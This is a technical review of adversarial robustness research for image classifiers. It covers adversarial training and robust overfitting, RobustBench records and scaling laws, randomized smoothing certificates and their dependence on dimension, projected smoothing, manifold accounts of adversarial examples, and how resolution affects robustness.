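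*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how properties of the data affect adversarial robustness. It reports that robust models need more training examples than merely accurate ones, and that adversarial examples are common where the data are sparse. These findings support a weaker version of the coverage argument, in which many nearby examples help even if their balls never reach the test image. Greater distance between classes also helps, though *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* found exceptions among altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

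### Robust overfitting

A network can become more robust inside its training balls while becoming less robust outside them. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) calls this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on attacked test images was 8.2 percentage points higher at the end of training than at its lowest. The rise begins soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps. In ordinary training, by contrast, test performance usually keeps improving as the training loss falls.

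The simplest remedy is to stop training early. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, reports results for TRADES, the variant of adversarial training from the nearest-neighbour comparison. The error rate on attacked test images was 43.4% when training stopped at the best point and rose to 50.6% when it ran to the end. The training balls are the same in both cases, so covering them more thoroughly did not help with the test images.

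Yang and colleagues' experiments with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, support the same conclusion. For one version of TRADES on CIFAR-10, dropout cut accuracy on attacked training images from 91.2% to 78.8% and raised it on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3%. Dropout didn't help every method, and with plain adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images hardly changed.

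### The record since 2018

Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images attacked within a radius of 8/255. In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench, a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), kept 73.71% at the same radius. RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers an entry's score if someone finds a stronger attack.

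The second entry adds a step called MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network to suppress small variations in its internal features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the extra step reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists 75.28% as the best result.

Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the published record has stood for some time. RobustBench's 98 entries for this radius average 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.4% under attack. The ten most robust average 93.7% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. The existence theorem gives no reason to expect such a loss, and Yang and colleagues attribute it to current training methods. *VanillaBench* shows that six years of further work have reduced the loss but not eliminated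 it.

### Hundreds of millions of generated images

Much of the recent progress came from adding artificial training images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated these images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps. They reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.58 points above the previous best, without using photographs from outside the dataset. The diffusion model had learned from CIFAR-10, so any new information in its images came from how it filled the gaps between photographs.

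Wang and colleagues used up to 50 million generated images, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million for their record. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on generated images alone. None of its training balls was centred on a real photograph, yet it classified 71.7% of attacked test images correctly.

Even with this growth in data, the defended region fills a negligible share of the input cube. Going from 50,000 balls to 300 million multiplies its volume by at most 6,000, which raises the upper limit on that share from 10^-3689 to 10^-3685. Enlarging the original balls by 0.3%, from 8/255 to 8.02/255, would add as much volume. Coverage of a tube also remains negligible, with the bound rising from below 10^-28 to below 10^-24 for the earlier 20-dimensional sheet with sides of length 1 and an l_2 radius of 0.5.

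The balls around the additional images probably don't reach the test images either. On a k-dimensional sheet, the typical distance to the nearest of n random examples shrinks like n^(-1/k). Haldar and colleagues estimated that k is between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10. In that range, 6,000 times as many images would reduce the average distance from 0.475 to between 0.18 and 0.36, which is still 6 to 12 times the radius of the balls. This estimate assumes that generated images spread over the sheet as photographs do. If the generator mostly produces near-copies of its training images, the distances would shrink even less.

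Data accounts for only part of the gain since 2018, because networks also became larger and training methods improved. A successor, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), separates the effects better. It keeps the images generated by the diffusion model, but also trains the classifier to bring its internal features for an attacked image closer to the features that the diffusion model computes for the unattacked one. Robust accuracy improved consistently on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and ImageNet. The extra signal adds no new images and no larger radius, so the improvement must come from what the network learned from the balls it already had.

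### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to find out how far more data and computing power could go. They fitted the test loss under attack with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, and E is the loss that remains. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The fitted formula predicted the results for two sets of generated images that they had left out of the fit.

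The formula implies that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images and unlimited computing power. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The record network took more than 10^21. A projection this far beyond the data could easily be wrong, and a better training method could change the formula's constants. A network at 90% would also exceed the 82% limit that Zhang and Evans estimated, unless its error rate on unaltered images were far below 8%.

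The projection also suggests that robustness would reach its ceiling long before the balls covered the test images. In the fitted formula, the best network size and the best number of images grow at about the same rate, so a run with 10^30 operations would use roughly 10^13 images. By the n^(-1/k) rule, the training set would need about 10^15 images for k = 9, and 10^28 for k = 20, to bring the nearest training image within one radius of a typical test image.

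To see what might cause a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues had three people and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. The researchers judged 727 of these images invalid because too few of the four could recognise the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. If people correctly classified every attacked test image that the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the projected ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the people's to 96.5%.

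The study was small, and all three people belonged to the research team. The close match with the ceiling may be partly luck, since the images came from attacks on one network and another network would have produced different ones. But the 727 images show that balls of the standard radius on CIFAR-10 can contain pictures of other classes, as Tramèr and colleagues found for balls on MNIST.

These images also limit what we can conclude from the existence theorem. The theorem's classifier would give each one its original label, even where people clearly see something else. The gap of 0.212 separates the photographs in the dataset, but not everything people would call a cat from everything they would call a dog.

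### Training images as a specification

All these scores are results against known attacks, not guarantees. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) share Goodfellow and Papernot's doubts about using balls around known images as a specification, meaning an exact statement of which inputs should get which label. On MNIST, even if every training image had a proof at a radius of 0.05, the largest in the 2021 verification contest, the proofs would cover none of the test images. Yang and colleagues' distances imply the same for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

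Geng and colleagues suggest using the network's internal activity instead. For any input, each hidden unit of the networks they study is either on or off. For each digit, they list the units that are on for at least 99% of its training images and those that are off for at least 99%. They then used a proof tool to show that every possible input that matches the list for the digit 1 gets the label 1. The list matched 84% of the test images of that digit and no test images of other digits.

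That region covers far more unseen images than the balls do. But the network itself defines the region, so the proof can't show that the images in it really show the digit 1. Static that switched the same units on and off would also be in the region.

The method is also weaker on CIFAR-10, where Geng and colleagues use the lists only to narrow down balls. They took seven images with known adversarial examples and tried to rule out one wrong label for each. At a radius of 0.12, with looser lists, they succeeded for three. The proofs apply only to the part of each ball that matches the list, and nobody knows the volume of that part. Geng and colleagues describe the space at this radius as 10^3072 times bigger than at 0.012, but that ratio compares whole balls.

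Geng and colleagues' objection is weaker when a defence can compute a certificate for each new input. The ball is then centred on the submitted input, however far that is from the training images. If an attacker has changed a photograph by less than the certified radius, the certificate guarantees that the original photograph would have received the same label.

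## Randomized smoothing: the volume of certified regions

Randomized smoothing computes a certificate for each new input, regardless of which network labelled it. In 2019 it was the only such method that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. It certifies l_2 balls, which fill a smaller and smaller fraction of the input cube as the dimension rises. A later variant certifies far larger regions instead.

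### From noisy votes to a radius

The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of each copy. An ordinary network labels the copies, and the most common label wins. Suppose the winner would get a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and no other label would get more than p_B. Then the smoothed label is constant within an l_2 distance of

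R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the network calls 90% of the copies "cat" and the other 10% "dog", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R is 0.64.

The proof uses the worst case, which is the network that loses votes fastest as the image moves. That network has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the image, so the vote is tied only after the image moves 1.28σ. Any other network with the same 90% needs a move at least that long to reach a tie. No larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

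Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues guess the most common class from 100 noisy copies of the image, then classify 100,000 more to find a lower limit on p_A with 99.9% confidence. Even if the network assigns that class to all 100,000 copies, the limit is only 99.993%, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

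With the best noise level σ for each radius, 49% of ImageNet test images were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The share was 37% at a radius of 1 and 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise, so accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44%.

The noise is typically much longer than the certified radius. In ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, while the certified radius is at most 1.9. Practically none of the noisy images that the network classifies for the vote lie inside the certified ball. The network therefore has to train on noisy images, because training on ordinary photographs would do little to prepare it for classifying them.

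### Why the radius doesn't keep up with the dimension

The formula for R doesn't contain d, so with the same noise and votes, the ball has the same radius in any number of dimensions. Its volume therefore shrinks factorially as d grows. A ball of radius 0.5 fills 10^-4390 of the cube on CIFAR-10, but only about 10^-342,000 of it on ImageNet.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the l_2 radius that contains a factor of 5/√d, and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. But the bound's other factor is a typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise. The √d terms cancel, leaving a bound of about 5σ, so for fixed σ this bound does not imply that the l_2 radius shrinks as d grows.

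The certified l_infinity radius shrinks as the dimension d grows, because the largest l_infinity ball inside an l_2 ball of radius R has a radius of R/√d. For R = 0.64, that is about 3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4/255 on ImageNet, where it is less than one brightness level. Certifying the usual 4/255 on ImageNet this way would require an l_2 radius of 6.1.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that other kinds of independent noise can't do much better. For p above 2, the largest l_p radius that the votes can certify falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for l_infinity. Their proof uses a network whose output depends only on the sum of all the values. An attacker who changes every value by ε moves this sum by εd, while independent noise mostly cancels out and moves it by only about σ√d, as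 with mean brightness in the evenly spread images. The two shifts are equal when ε is about σ/√d.

Using noise that is not independent across pixels doesn't avoid the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) considers smoothing certificates that must hold for every possible network. Noisy copies of the original and altered images must then be hard to tell apart, because otherwise some network could classify them differently. For l_infinity balls of a fixed radius, this forces the variance of the noise to grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixel values. Since pixel values have a limited range, the noise eventually overwhelms the image as d grows.

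Cohen and colleagues partly answered this by noting that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels turns each pixel into 16, and averaging those 16 cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. A network could therefore tolerate four times the σ, which is the growth that Blum and colleagues require when d grows sixteenfold. This works when the extra pixels show the same scene in more detail. It has not worked so far across datasets, where the certified l_2 radius is about the same on small images as on large ones.

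### A second set of votes

The barrier applies to certificates based on the vote shares under a single kind of noise. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second vote under different noise, which rules out some of the worst-case networks. The paper proves that the certified l_2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d if the network meets a certain condition and d is large enough. On ImageNet that would be 7.8σ, about twice the ordinary method's maximum, and the corresponding l_infinity radius would no longer shrink with d.

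The condition is that the network is right on essentially all noisy copies whose noise is shorter than some length T, where T is large enough that a fixed share of Gaussian noise, such as half, is shorter than it. Li and colleagues call this "concentration", a third meaning of the word. In high dimensions nearly all Gaussian noise has a length close to σ√d, so T is close to σ√d too.

They then smooth with noise whose length varies much more but has the same average square. The distribution of lengths is skewed, and with their ImageNet settings about 57% of noise samples are shorter than σ√d. Moving the image by r adds about r² to the squared distance between the original image and a typical noisy copy, since the noise is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. If r is a small enough fraction of σ√d, more than half of the noisy copies still land where the network is right, so the smoothed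 classifier's label doesn't change.

The growth with √d thus comes largely from the condition. To certify a radius of 0.02σ√d, the network must already be right almost everywhere in a ball fifty times as wide. Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet network may satisfy this for a significant portion of inputs, but no finite number of votes can confirm it. They acknowledge that sampling error quickly suppresses the growth, although their certificates were still consistently larger than the usual ones. In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) changed the shape of the noise and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4%. The shape that helped most in practice differed from the one that should work best in theory, because real networks don't satisfy the condition well.

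For images, no method could improve on √d by more than a constant factor, because the cube's diagonal has length √d. A ball of radius c√d has a volume of roughly (4.13c)^d. With σ = 1 and the proven constant, this is 0.083^d, so the volume still vanishes as d grows, but exponentially instead of factorially.

### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, change the shape of the region instead. They calculate the training images' principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the input space ordered by how much the images vary along them, and keep only the first p. For each new image, their classifier does the following:

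1. It reduces the image to p numbers, its coordinates along the kept directions.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to those p numbers, many times over.
3. It turns each noisy list back into an image and lets the network vote.

The usual formula gives a radius R in the p-dimensional space. The first step removes changes along the other d − p directions, so they can't affect the label. The certified region therefore contains every change whose component in the kept directions has length at most R. With two kept directions out of three, this is a disc stretched into a column. In general, it is a p-dimensional ball stretched along all the discarded directions until it reaches the walls of the cube.

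To find its volume, Pfrommer and colleagues use a theorem from 1979, which states that any flat slice through the centre of a cube with sides of 1 has a volume of at least 1, measured in the slice's own dimension. Most images are some way from the centre. Let t be the smallest l_infinity distance from the centre that an image can reach by moving along the discarded directions. The certified volume is then at least

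π^(p/2)·R^p/Γ(p/2 + 1) · (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p),

provided that R + t is at most 0.5. The factorial now depends on p instead of d. A smaller radius can make the right-hand side larger, and any radius below the certified one is also valid, so they use whichever gives the most volume.

They kept 450 of 3,072 directions for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN. The volumes below are medians over correctly classified test images.

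| Certified region | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | 10^-3175 | 91.4% | 10^-1578 |
| l_2 balls | 87.8% | 10^-4377 | 92.6% | 10^-4280 |
| Ellipsoids (ANCER) | 87.4% | 10^-3881 | 91.2% | 10^-4031 |
| l_infinity balls | 85.4% | 10^-6102 | 92.6% | 10^-6171 |
| l_1 balls | 83.8% | 10^-9573 | 93.0% | 10^-9573 |

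Projection lowers accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on SVHN compared with ordinary l_2 smoothing. The comparison with ellipsoids favours the ellipsoids, because ANCER fits the noise to each input separately, which makes its certificates invalid unless a memory step is added. Pfrommer and colleagues left that step out and treated the result as an upper limit on what such methods can achieve.

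The gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 is a factor of only about 2.5 in each of the 3,072 dimensions. A cube with the same volume as the median l_2 ball has sides of 0.038, and one with the volume of the projected region has sides of 0.093. On SVHN the sides grow from 0.040 to 0.31. These figures are also lower limits. The CIFAR-10 median corresponds to a radius of only about 0.014 in the formula, while the votes certify radii similar to those of ordinary smoothing, whose median here is about 0.5.

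Those similar radii matter more against an l_2 attacker than the volume does, because the shortest way out of the region is still a step of length R in a direction that the projection keeps. Projection has therefore multiplied the certified volume by at least 10^1202 but left the guarantee against an attacker with an l_2 budget roughly unchanged.

### Do harmful changes point off the manifold?

The extra volume would still be valuable if attackers mostly used the discarded directions. Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on an ordinary network trained with noise. They confined an attack to the directions beyond those that account for 99% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN. It succeeded about as often as an unrestricted l_infinity attack with a quarter of the radius, and far more often than random noise of the same size. People could still easily recognise the altered images at a radius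 of 32/255. Projected smoothing that keeps fewer directions is provably immune to these attacks.

But the fourfold handicap suggests that this network was most sensitive in the directions that projection keeps. On CIFAR-10, 620 components account for 99% of the variance, so the attacker still had about 2,450 of the 3,072 directions. If the network had been equally sensitive in all 3,072, an l_2 attacker without those 620 would have had to move only about 12% farther. The comparison is rough, because the attacks used l_infinity and the restricted search is also harder.

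Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, give a more general reason to expect attacks off the manifold. In their account, training first pulls the boundary between two classes close to the whole data manifold, and then pushes shallow dimples into it so that each training example is on the correct side. The nearest point of the boundary is then a short step off the manifold, even if the nearest image of another class is far away. Plots of the boundary in small two- and three-dimensional examples show both phases. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then stopped falling, which fits the account but doesn't show any dimples.

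They also measured attacks on real images. They approximated the manifold near each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and then rebuilds it. They split each attack into a part along the manifold and a part off it, and also ran attacks that had to stay on the manifold. The last column gives the extra distance expected if the network's gradient pointed in a random direction.

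| Dataset | Directions along the surface | Their share of the attack's effect | Distance needed on the surface | Expected for a random gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 16 of 784 (2.0%) | 8% | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 (4.2%) | 4% | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 (2.4%) | 2% | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

The small effects are weak evidence for dimples, although Shamir and colleagues take them as evidence that networks rely mainly on off-manifold changes. Most directions lead off the manifold anyway, as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment with circles. If the gradient were random, the manifold's share of the effect would equal its share of the directions, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the two are nearly equal. On MNIST the network is more sensitive along the manifold than chance would predict. Attacks confined to the manifold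 still need to go several times as far, so a defence that could remove all off-manifold directions would help a good deal.

But it would not remove all errors. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, using the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For ordinary attacks, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles. They also searched for errors by adjusting only the shift, shear, scale and rotation, so that every result was another possible image of the same letter. They found such errors, though with more difficulty. They found similar errors on real datasets with an approximate manifold, such as a handwritten 8 that had lost its tail.

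As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, errors on the manifold became rarer along with ordinary test errors, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before unless the network had adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold are simply failures to generalise. Stretching a certified region along discarded directions does not prevent these errors, because the images that cause them differ from the original image in the directions that matter.

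### What the extra volume contains

Almost all of the region that projection adds is far from the image. On SVHN, all but a fraction 10^-38 of the median region's volume is at an l_2 distance of more than 4, which is like moving every value by 18 brightness levels. A person could probably still read a house number under that much static. But the region extends to the walls of the cube, and for a mid-grey picture it includes fine-grained patterns that move values by 100 levels or more. A person would see many of these as noise, but the certificate guarantees that the classifier still gives them the original image's label.

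The constant label may be wrong for other inputs in the region. In photographs, the discarded directions mostly hold fine detail. Suppose someone draws a cat over a smooth picture of a frog, using a fine checkerboard texture whose light and dark squares cancel out. The projection would remove most of the drawing, and the classifier would still label the picture a frog. Nobody has tested projected smoothing on such pictures, and 32 × 32 pixels leave little room for them. However, Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits show the same failure in much smaller regions.

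A larger certified volume is not always better. Keeping fewer directions generally enlarges the certified region until the network can no longer classify the images correctly. In the extreme, a classifier that gives every input the same label has a certified region that fills the whole cube.

### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. One of their examples is a classifier that always returns the same label with 75% of the vote, so it certifies every input and is usually wrong. In papers on certification, researchers check labels against a test set with known answers, but those answers aren't available when a system is in use.

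As a result, an input that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate. Suppose someone changes a picture of a stop sign so much that 90% of its noisy copies get the label "speed limit". With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier certifies "speed limit" at a radius of 0.64, as it would for a genuine speed-limit sign. The certificate rules out only that the altered picture was made by changing a correctly labelled picture by less than 0.64.

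Cullen and colleagues also raise the familiar objection that an attacker need not use the certified norm. An l_2 certificate of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 does not rule out l_infinity attacks just above 2.3/255. Many certificates are too small to rule out even changes that nobody would notice. A company may nevertheless take the word "guarantee" to mean that it needs no other protection, which Cullen and colleagues call "security theater".

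They consider the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, and agree that it can improve security, but they think overconfidence may cancel the benefit. They offer little evidence of how users respond. Their technical points also don't undermine certified accuracy as a measure. If 49% of ImageNet test images have correct labels and certificates of 0.5, no l_2 attack within that radius can change the smoothed classifier's label on those images, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Cohen and colleagues note that such an attacker can still push the vote close to a tie and make the sampling procedure return no label.

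A certificate can help an attacker who sees it. It gives a distance within which no change to the input will alter the model's prediction, so the attacker can skip that region and search farther out. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

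## The same images at higher resolution: shrinking classes and easier attacks

Networks resist attacks much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and some researchers suspect that robustness gets harder to achieve as the number of dimensions rises. But the datasets also differ in content. An MNIST digit is a few white strokes, while an ImageNet photograph may show any of a thousand kinds of object against any background. A test of whether dimension itself makes classifiers vulnerable has to change the number of pixels while keeping the pictures the same.

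### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, a digit grows from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels, which raises d from 784 to 3,136. Ordinary networks were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits.

The best possible classifier, however, does not get worse. Suppose that every classifier for the original digits has an adversarial example within an l_2 distance of ε for at least a share p of the images. Shafahi and colleagues prove that every classifier for the enlarged digits then has one within bε for at least the same share, and that the converse also holds. The proof builds a classifier for one size out of a classifier for the other:

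- To classify small digits with a classifier for large ones, enlarge each digit first. The enlargement repeats every pixel's change b² times, so a change with an l_2 size of ε becomes one of size bε.
- To classify large digits with a classifier for small ones, average each block first. Averaging divides the l_2 size of a change by at least b, so a change of size bε becomes one of at most ε.

Each combined classifier fails only when the classifier inside it fails, so neither image size can have a better limit than the other. An l_2 change of bε in the larger image is spread over b² times as many pixels, so it alters each pixel by as much as a change of ε does in the smaller image. Under l_infinity, the same two constructions show that the limit does not change with resolution.

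The averaging step also gives a practical way to turn any robust network for small digits into an equally robust one for large digits. The enlarged digits lie in a 784-dimensional subspace, so for b = 2 the codimension is 2,352. Averaging removes the part of any change that is perpendicular to this subspace, so the high codimension does not make the resulting classifier less robust.

Shafahi and colleagues explain the result by saying that U_c, the highest density in a class, grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions in their cube theorem. Strictly, U_c is infinite for enlarged digits, because they lie on a flat sheet that has no volume in the larger space. The result still holds because its proof doesn't use U_c.

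Adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling. The l_2 change needed to fool them doubled when the images grew from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112 × 112. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the limit of robustness for any classifier. The doubling is weak evidence for that, because a mediocre network that first averaged the larger images down to 28 × 28 would show it too.

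Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10, which has almost the same number of dimensions (3,072) and also ten classes. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. The number of input dimensions can't explain this difference, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of the photographs. They think the photographs lie near manifolds of higher dimension. Haldar and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension with three methods. Two gave about 14 for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, but the third gave 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10.

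### Per pixel or in total?

Whether attacks get easier at higher resolution can depend on how one measures them. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) argue for holding the change per pixel fixed. The l_p size of the attack must then grow with the input dimension d like d^(1/p), which is √d for l_2 and constant for l_infinity. An image's l_2 length also grows like √d as its resolution rises, so this rule maintains a constant ratio between the l_2 lengths of the image and the perturbation, which is a rough guide to whether people can see the perturbation.

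The rule is misleading when the new pixels are not part of the picture. Haldar and colleagues added a plain grey border to MNIST digits, and ordinary networks became less robust as the border widened. Fooling a classifier that crops the border takes the same total l_2 change as before. But a border three pixels wide raises d from 784 to 1,156, so the mean squared change per pixel falls by 32%.

Total distance is the more useful measure for random noise. The chance that Gaussian noise of a given strength per pixel crosses a flat boundary depends on the l_2 distance to that boundary, whatever the number of pixels, as in randomized smoothing. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, instead fixes the total length r of the random change. Like Sutton and colleagues, she finds that the chance of crossing a flat boundary shrinks exponentially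 with d. For a boundary at distance a, the chance is below exp(−a²d/(2r²)). She extends the result to deep networks made of standard units. Her lower bounds on robustness rise rapidly with d, so she concludes that such networks suit high-dimensional data. Part of the gain arises because a fixed total length means less noise per pixel as d grows. If the noise per pixel is fixed instead, r² grows in proportion to d, and the bound improves only if a grows too.

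### Weights that start too large

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues look for the cause of the vulnerability in the networks rather than the images. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that shifting each of d pixels by ε can change a weighted sum of them by ε·m·d, where m is the average size of the weights. Programmers start a network with random weights of about 1/√d, because much smaller weights would make the signal shrink towards zero over many layers and much larger ones would make it grow far too large. With weights of that size, the attacker can change the sum by about ε√d, which is eight times as much at 256 × 256 pixels as at 32 × 32.

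Untrained networks with many layers provably follow the same law, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The theorem doesn't cover residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that many modern networks use. It implies that the l_2 distance an attacker needs stays roughly constant while the image's l_2 norm grows like √d.

To test whether training removes this effect, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at every size. On test images, accuracy without alterations did not depend on image size, but the networks' sensitivity to small changes still grew like √d. On the training images, that growth disappeared during training. The researchers suggest that a network tends to revert to its initial sensitivity away from its training images.

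Adversarial training reduced the growth. When the training was strong enough, the growth disappeared, and networks at all four sizes reached the same balance between accuracy and robustness. The attacks in this test changed each value by at most 0.08% of its range, a fifth of a brightness level, so the result may not extend to the usual radius of 8/255.

Copied pixels add no information, unlike the extra pixels of a sharper photograph. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ImageNet photographs from twelve broad classes, using both 256 × 256 pixel images and shrunken copies. Ordinary networks again became more vulnerable as resolution rose. Adversarial training, however, gave a better balance between accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones.

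Networks can also be made more robust by shrinking the image from layer to layer with plain averages, instead of the learned weighted sums that many use. An average over *a* pixels gives each one a weight of 1/*a*, far below the usual 1/√*a*. In theory, a network that shrank the image only by averaging would be no more sensitive at high resolution than at low. On CIFAR-10, networks with averaging were more robust than the others, but less robust than the theory predicted.

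Two other experiments also found that ordinary networks were generally easier to attack at higher resolution. Haldar and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. As the number of dimensions rose 25-fold, the networks became more vulnerable to l_infinity attacks, while the estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed (from 28.9 to 31.3 by one method). *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images and found that robustness generally fell as the images grew, although under most of the attacks it was also worse when they were very small.

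### A robust class must be localised

A classifier can be robust at high resolution only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small part of the input space. Pal and colleagues prove a version of this for inputs inside an l_2 ball of radius 1. If a classifier keeps the right label on at least a share 1 − δ of inputs when an attacker can move them by up to ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·exp(−εd), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. Such a class is called localised here.

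The proof starts from the region A that the classifier labels, say, "cat". A cat photograph is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies in A. The safe photographs therefore lie in a smaller region A′, which is A with a layer of thickness ε peeled off. Adding a ball of radius ε to every point of A′ gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a minimum for the volume of such a sum:

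vol(A)^(1/d) ≥ vol(A′)^(1/d) + ε·vol(B)^(1/d),

where B is the ball of radius 1 that contains all inputs. Since A fits inside B, the last term is at least ε·vol(A)^(1/d), and rearranging gives

vol(A′) ≤ (1 − ε)^d · vol(A).

With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the safe region takes up less than 10^-140 of A's volume. For the same reason, nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies just under its surface.

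The theorem requires little localisation when one class dominates the data. If 95% of the images show dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is robust on 95% of them, and its region A is the whole ball. Part of the conclusion also follows from the set-up. Pal and colleagues assume that all data lie at least ε from the ball's surface, and the inner ball of radius 1 − ε has only (1 − ε)^d of the full ball's volume. The theorem adds that the class fills no more than that share of its own region.

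The proof of the cube theorem leads to a similar conclusion without this assumption. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class, the proof limits how much of the cube can be both in that class and safe from l_2 changes. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, the limit is mild, since a sharper form of the bound allows the safe part to fill about a tenth of the cube. The same change per pixel on an ImageNet photograph has an l_2 size of 3.5, and the safe part must then fill less than 10^-18 of the cube.

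A classifier can be robust on a class only if the class fills a tiny share of the cube. If cats filled a fixed share at every resolution, no classifier that labelled at most half of the cube as cats could protect most cat images against a fixed change per pixel as resolution rose. In the volume count, by contrast, the tiny share of the cube inside the defended balls looked like a weakness of the defence.

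Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore call classes strongly localised if each has a set that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then label every point within ε of one set with that set's class, leaving out points that are also within ε of another. If an input lies in its own class's set and more than 2ε from all the others, moving it by up to ε can't change its label. The classifier's error under attack is therefore at most δ + γ.

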